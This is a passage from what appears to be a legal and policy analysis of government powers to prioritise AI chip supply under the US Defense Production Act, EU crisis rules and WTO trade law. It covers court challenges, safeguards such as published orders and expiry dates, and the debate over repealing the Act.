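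The First Amendment also limits the conditions a government can attach to benefits. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not make groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS. Requiring a developer to pass a security test in return for priority access would be much safer legally than requiring it to praise the government's AI policy. But the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of speech. Officials who want to punish a critic could therefore demand a term they know the company will refuse.

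### What would limit an order in Europe

An EU order would have to be proportionate, meaning suitable for its purpose, no more burdensome than necessary, and not excessive for the benefit it brings. If the European Commission ordered a German fab to make power chips for a cloud company first, the fab could ask the EU's courts to cancel the order. It might argue that the cloud company had enough stock, or that a smaller order would have kept the company's services running. The crisis rules allow the Commission to use these orders only as a last resort, so the fab could also use the Commission's own record to challenge whether the order met that requirement.

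The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, but lets the law restrict how owners use it when the general interest requires it. The chipmaker would keep its factory and be paid for its chips, so its best argument would be that the price was too low. Customers whose deliveries were postponed would have a harder time, because they would usually have to show that the government's order concerned them directly and individually before a court would hear their case.

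State-aid law, which limits the free computing time that countries can give companies, would probably not cover the order to the German fab, even if the price were low. In *PreussenElektra* (2001), the Court of Justice found that a German law making power companies buy renewable electricity at minimum prices was not state aid, because the money came from private companies, not the state.

These rules protect better against favouritism in subsidies. If Germany gave a politically connected AI company €50 million of computing time without the Commission's approval, the Commission could make the company repay it with interest. No similar body polices federal subsidies in the United States. But the Commission controls only aid from member states, and nobody applies the same test to the EU's own money.

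### What trade law adds

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid governments to restrict exports except through taxes, although they allow temporary limits to relieve critical shortages of essential products. A US priority order doesn't ban exports, but it could take chips that European customers had already ordered. It might therefore break the rules even without a written ban. In 1988 a panel under GATT, the agreement that preceded the WTO, found that Japan had unlawfully restricted semiconductor exports, partly through informal guidance to its chipmakers. A right of first refusal like the one in the GAIN AI Act would be easier to challenge, because it holds back exports directly.

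Governments can defend such measures as necessary for their essential security interests. This exception covers supplies for the military, so it fits an order for a weapons laboratory well. An order for the donor's company would be much harder to defend. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges may check whether a claimed emergency exists, but the United States maintains that each country decides this for itself.

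The subsidy rules forbid payments that depend on using domestic goods instead of imports. They also let other countries respond to subsidies that harm their industries. A rated order at the normal price is not a subsidy, but a European order for a million chips at €10 each, when other buyers would pay €20, gives the recipient a €10 million advantage. A foreign government could then argue that the EU had directed a private company to provide a subsidy.

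Trade law would give the rival little protection in any of these cases, because only governments can bring complaints and the process takes years. The WTO's appeals body has also been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

### Which safeguards would help?

Courts mostly act after the damage is done, so the design of the powers matters at least as much as court review. Seven safeguards could reduce misuse, but each would still allow some.

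| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow triggers | Using a defence law for ordinary politics | Emergencies that a president declares himself |
| Expiry dates | Keeping a power that Congress no longer supports | Misuse before the date |
| Published orders | Secret favours | Threats that never become orders |
| Independent allocation | Choosing allies | Pressure on the people who allocate |
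| Compensation | Ordering more than the government needs | Favours that are worth the cost |
| Quick court review | Winning by delay | Companies that are afraid to sue |
| Reports to the legislature | Hiding a pattern of favours | A legislature that supports the favours |

Agencies can publish their orders only if they keep track of them. In November 2020, GAO found that agencies had trouble tracking the priority-rated contracts they had placed during the pandemic. Russell told Congress that in July 2021, more than a year after the emergency began, the White House budget office created a way to collect COVID-related ratings. Four years later, GAO still had only a rough estimate of the Pentagon's total. If records of accelerator orders were as poor, a university whose chips arrived late could not find out whether a government order had caused the delay.

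H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the Act, would require a dashboard listing every action agencies take under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. Each agency would also have to report yearly on its strategy, spending plans and all its actions since the last report. An agency that repeatedly failed to submit complete reports could face delayed access to the Act's fund. For secret military orders, the dashboard could show totals while the responsible committees saw the details.

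The bill would also bar some politically connected companies from the Act's subsidies and loans. A company would be ineligible if the president, the vice president or a member of the committee that coordinates the Act held at least 20% of any class of its shares. The rule would cover their spouses, children and children's spouses, but not siblings, friends or donors. But a president's son could own 19% of a $10 billion chip company, a $1.9 billion stake, and the company could still get a subsidy. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the ban applies only to financial incentives, so it would not stop a priority order that put an ineligible company's chips first.

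Independence is the bill's weakest point. It would move many funding decisions from the president to members of the coordinating committee. But the president's budget director would run that committee, his national security adviser would chair it and the Treasury secretary would manage the fund, and the president can dismiss all three. The committee's history isn't encouraging either. Congress created it in 2009 and told the president to appoint an executive director, but no president did, and Congress later dropped the requirement. A more independent design would have experts rank applicants by published rules, as EuroHPC does for its largest grants, and require officials to explain any departure from the ranking in writing.

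Expiry dates give Congress regular chances to narrow the Act, but it doesn't always take them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the August draft of the stopgap funding bill, changed only the Act's expiry date. The Senate passed the bill 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A member who objected to how the president used the Act could not vote against extending it without also voting against funding the whole government.

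Compensation for displaced customers would fill the gap that *Omnia* left. Say the 20,000 accelerators reach them three months late, and they rent replacements at $3 per GPU-hour:

20,000 × 24 hours × 90 days × $3 ≈ $130 million

At $30,000 each, the accelerators cost $600 million, so paying the customers would add about 22% to the cost. An agency with a real emergency would probably accept that, but one that only wanted a more convenient delivery date might wait its turn, especially if the money came from its own budget.

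Reviews also have to be fast. Anthropic waited six months for a final ruling in California and almost seven for one in Washington. By then, a supplier would have filled an order for one quarter's accelerators. Courts can grant temporary relief sooner, but judges hesitate when the government cites security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, reasoning that the risk to Anthropic was financial and that the country was in "an active military conflict", according to MLex (2026). Yet the courts settled the case over Truman's steel seizure, also a wartime measure, in eight weeks. Congress could set a deadline of similar length for challenges to compute orders.

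### Would it be safer to give up the powers?

Some critics doubt that better procedures are enough. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a law made for war has become a general tool of presidential economic intervention. He says presidents of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries as the meaning of national defence has expanded.

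Critics made the same complaint under President Biden. R Street, a free-market think tank, objected in *President Biden’s Defense Production Act power grab* when he used the Act for minerals in electric car batteries. National Taxpayers Union warned in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* that his 2023 AI order would make the executive branch a "gatekeeper for AI", although the order used the Act only to demand information. Each party has now seen the other use the Act for projects it opposes, which may help explain why the House committee unanimously backed limits on the Act.

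Supporters of the Act worry more about what would happen without it. If the government could only ask for accelerators that a weapons laboratory or hospital system urgently needed, a few chip designers and cloud companies would decide whether to supply them. Those companies favour some customers over others and are accountable to shareholders rather than voters. Dodge (2024) thinks the government underuses the Act because most agencies don't know how to use it effectively. He has also proposed using it to acquire chips for a public cloud, according to Vanderbilt University's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*.

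Schadlow, writing for the Hudson Institute think tank, finds that the offices that run the Act are often short of staff and expertise. This should worry both sides, because officials who can't judge a project themselves are more likely to rely on the company that proposes it or on instructions from the White House.

Cato's case is most convincing for subsidies, where the president can declare almost anything essential to defence and waive the spending limits. It is weaker for priority orders, because these are mostly routine military purchases and even R Street's *Stop Misusing and Abusing the Defense Production Act* accepts using the Act for security needs that the market doesn't meet. The argument about dependence is also stronger for some products than others. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", which weakens the case for compelling one AI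 developer, but a government that needs leading accelerators has far fewer alternatives.

Repealing the Defense Production Act would also have prevented only part of what happened in 2026. It would have stopped the energy payments and removed one of Hegseth's two threats. But the government used procurement laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and export law to take its models off the market, so Congress would have to change those laws separately.
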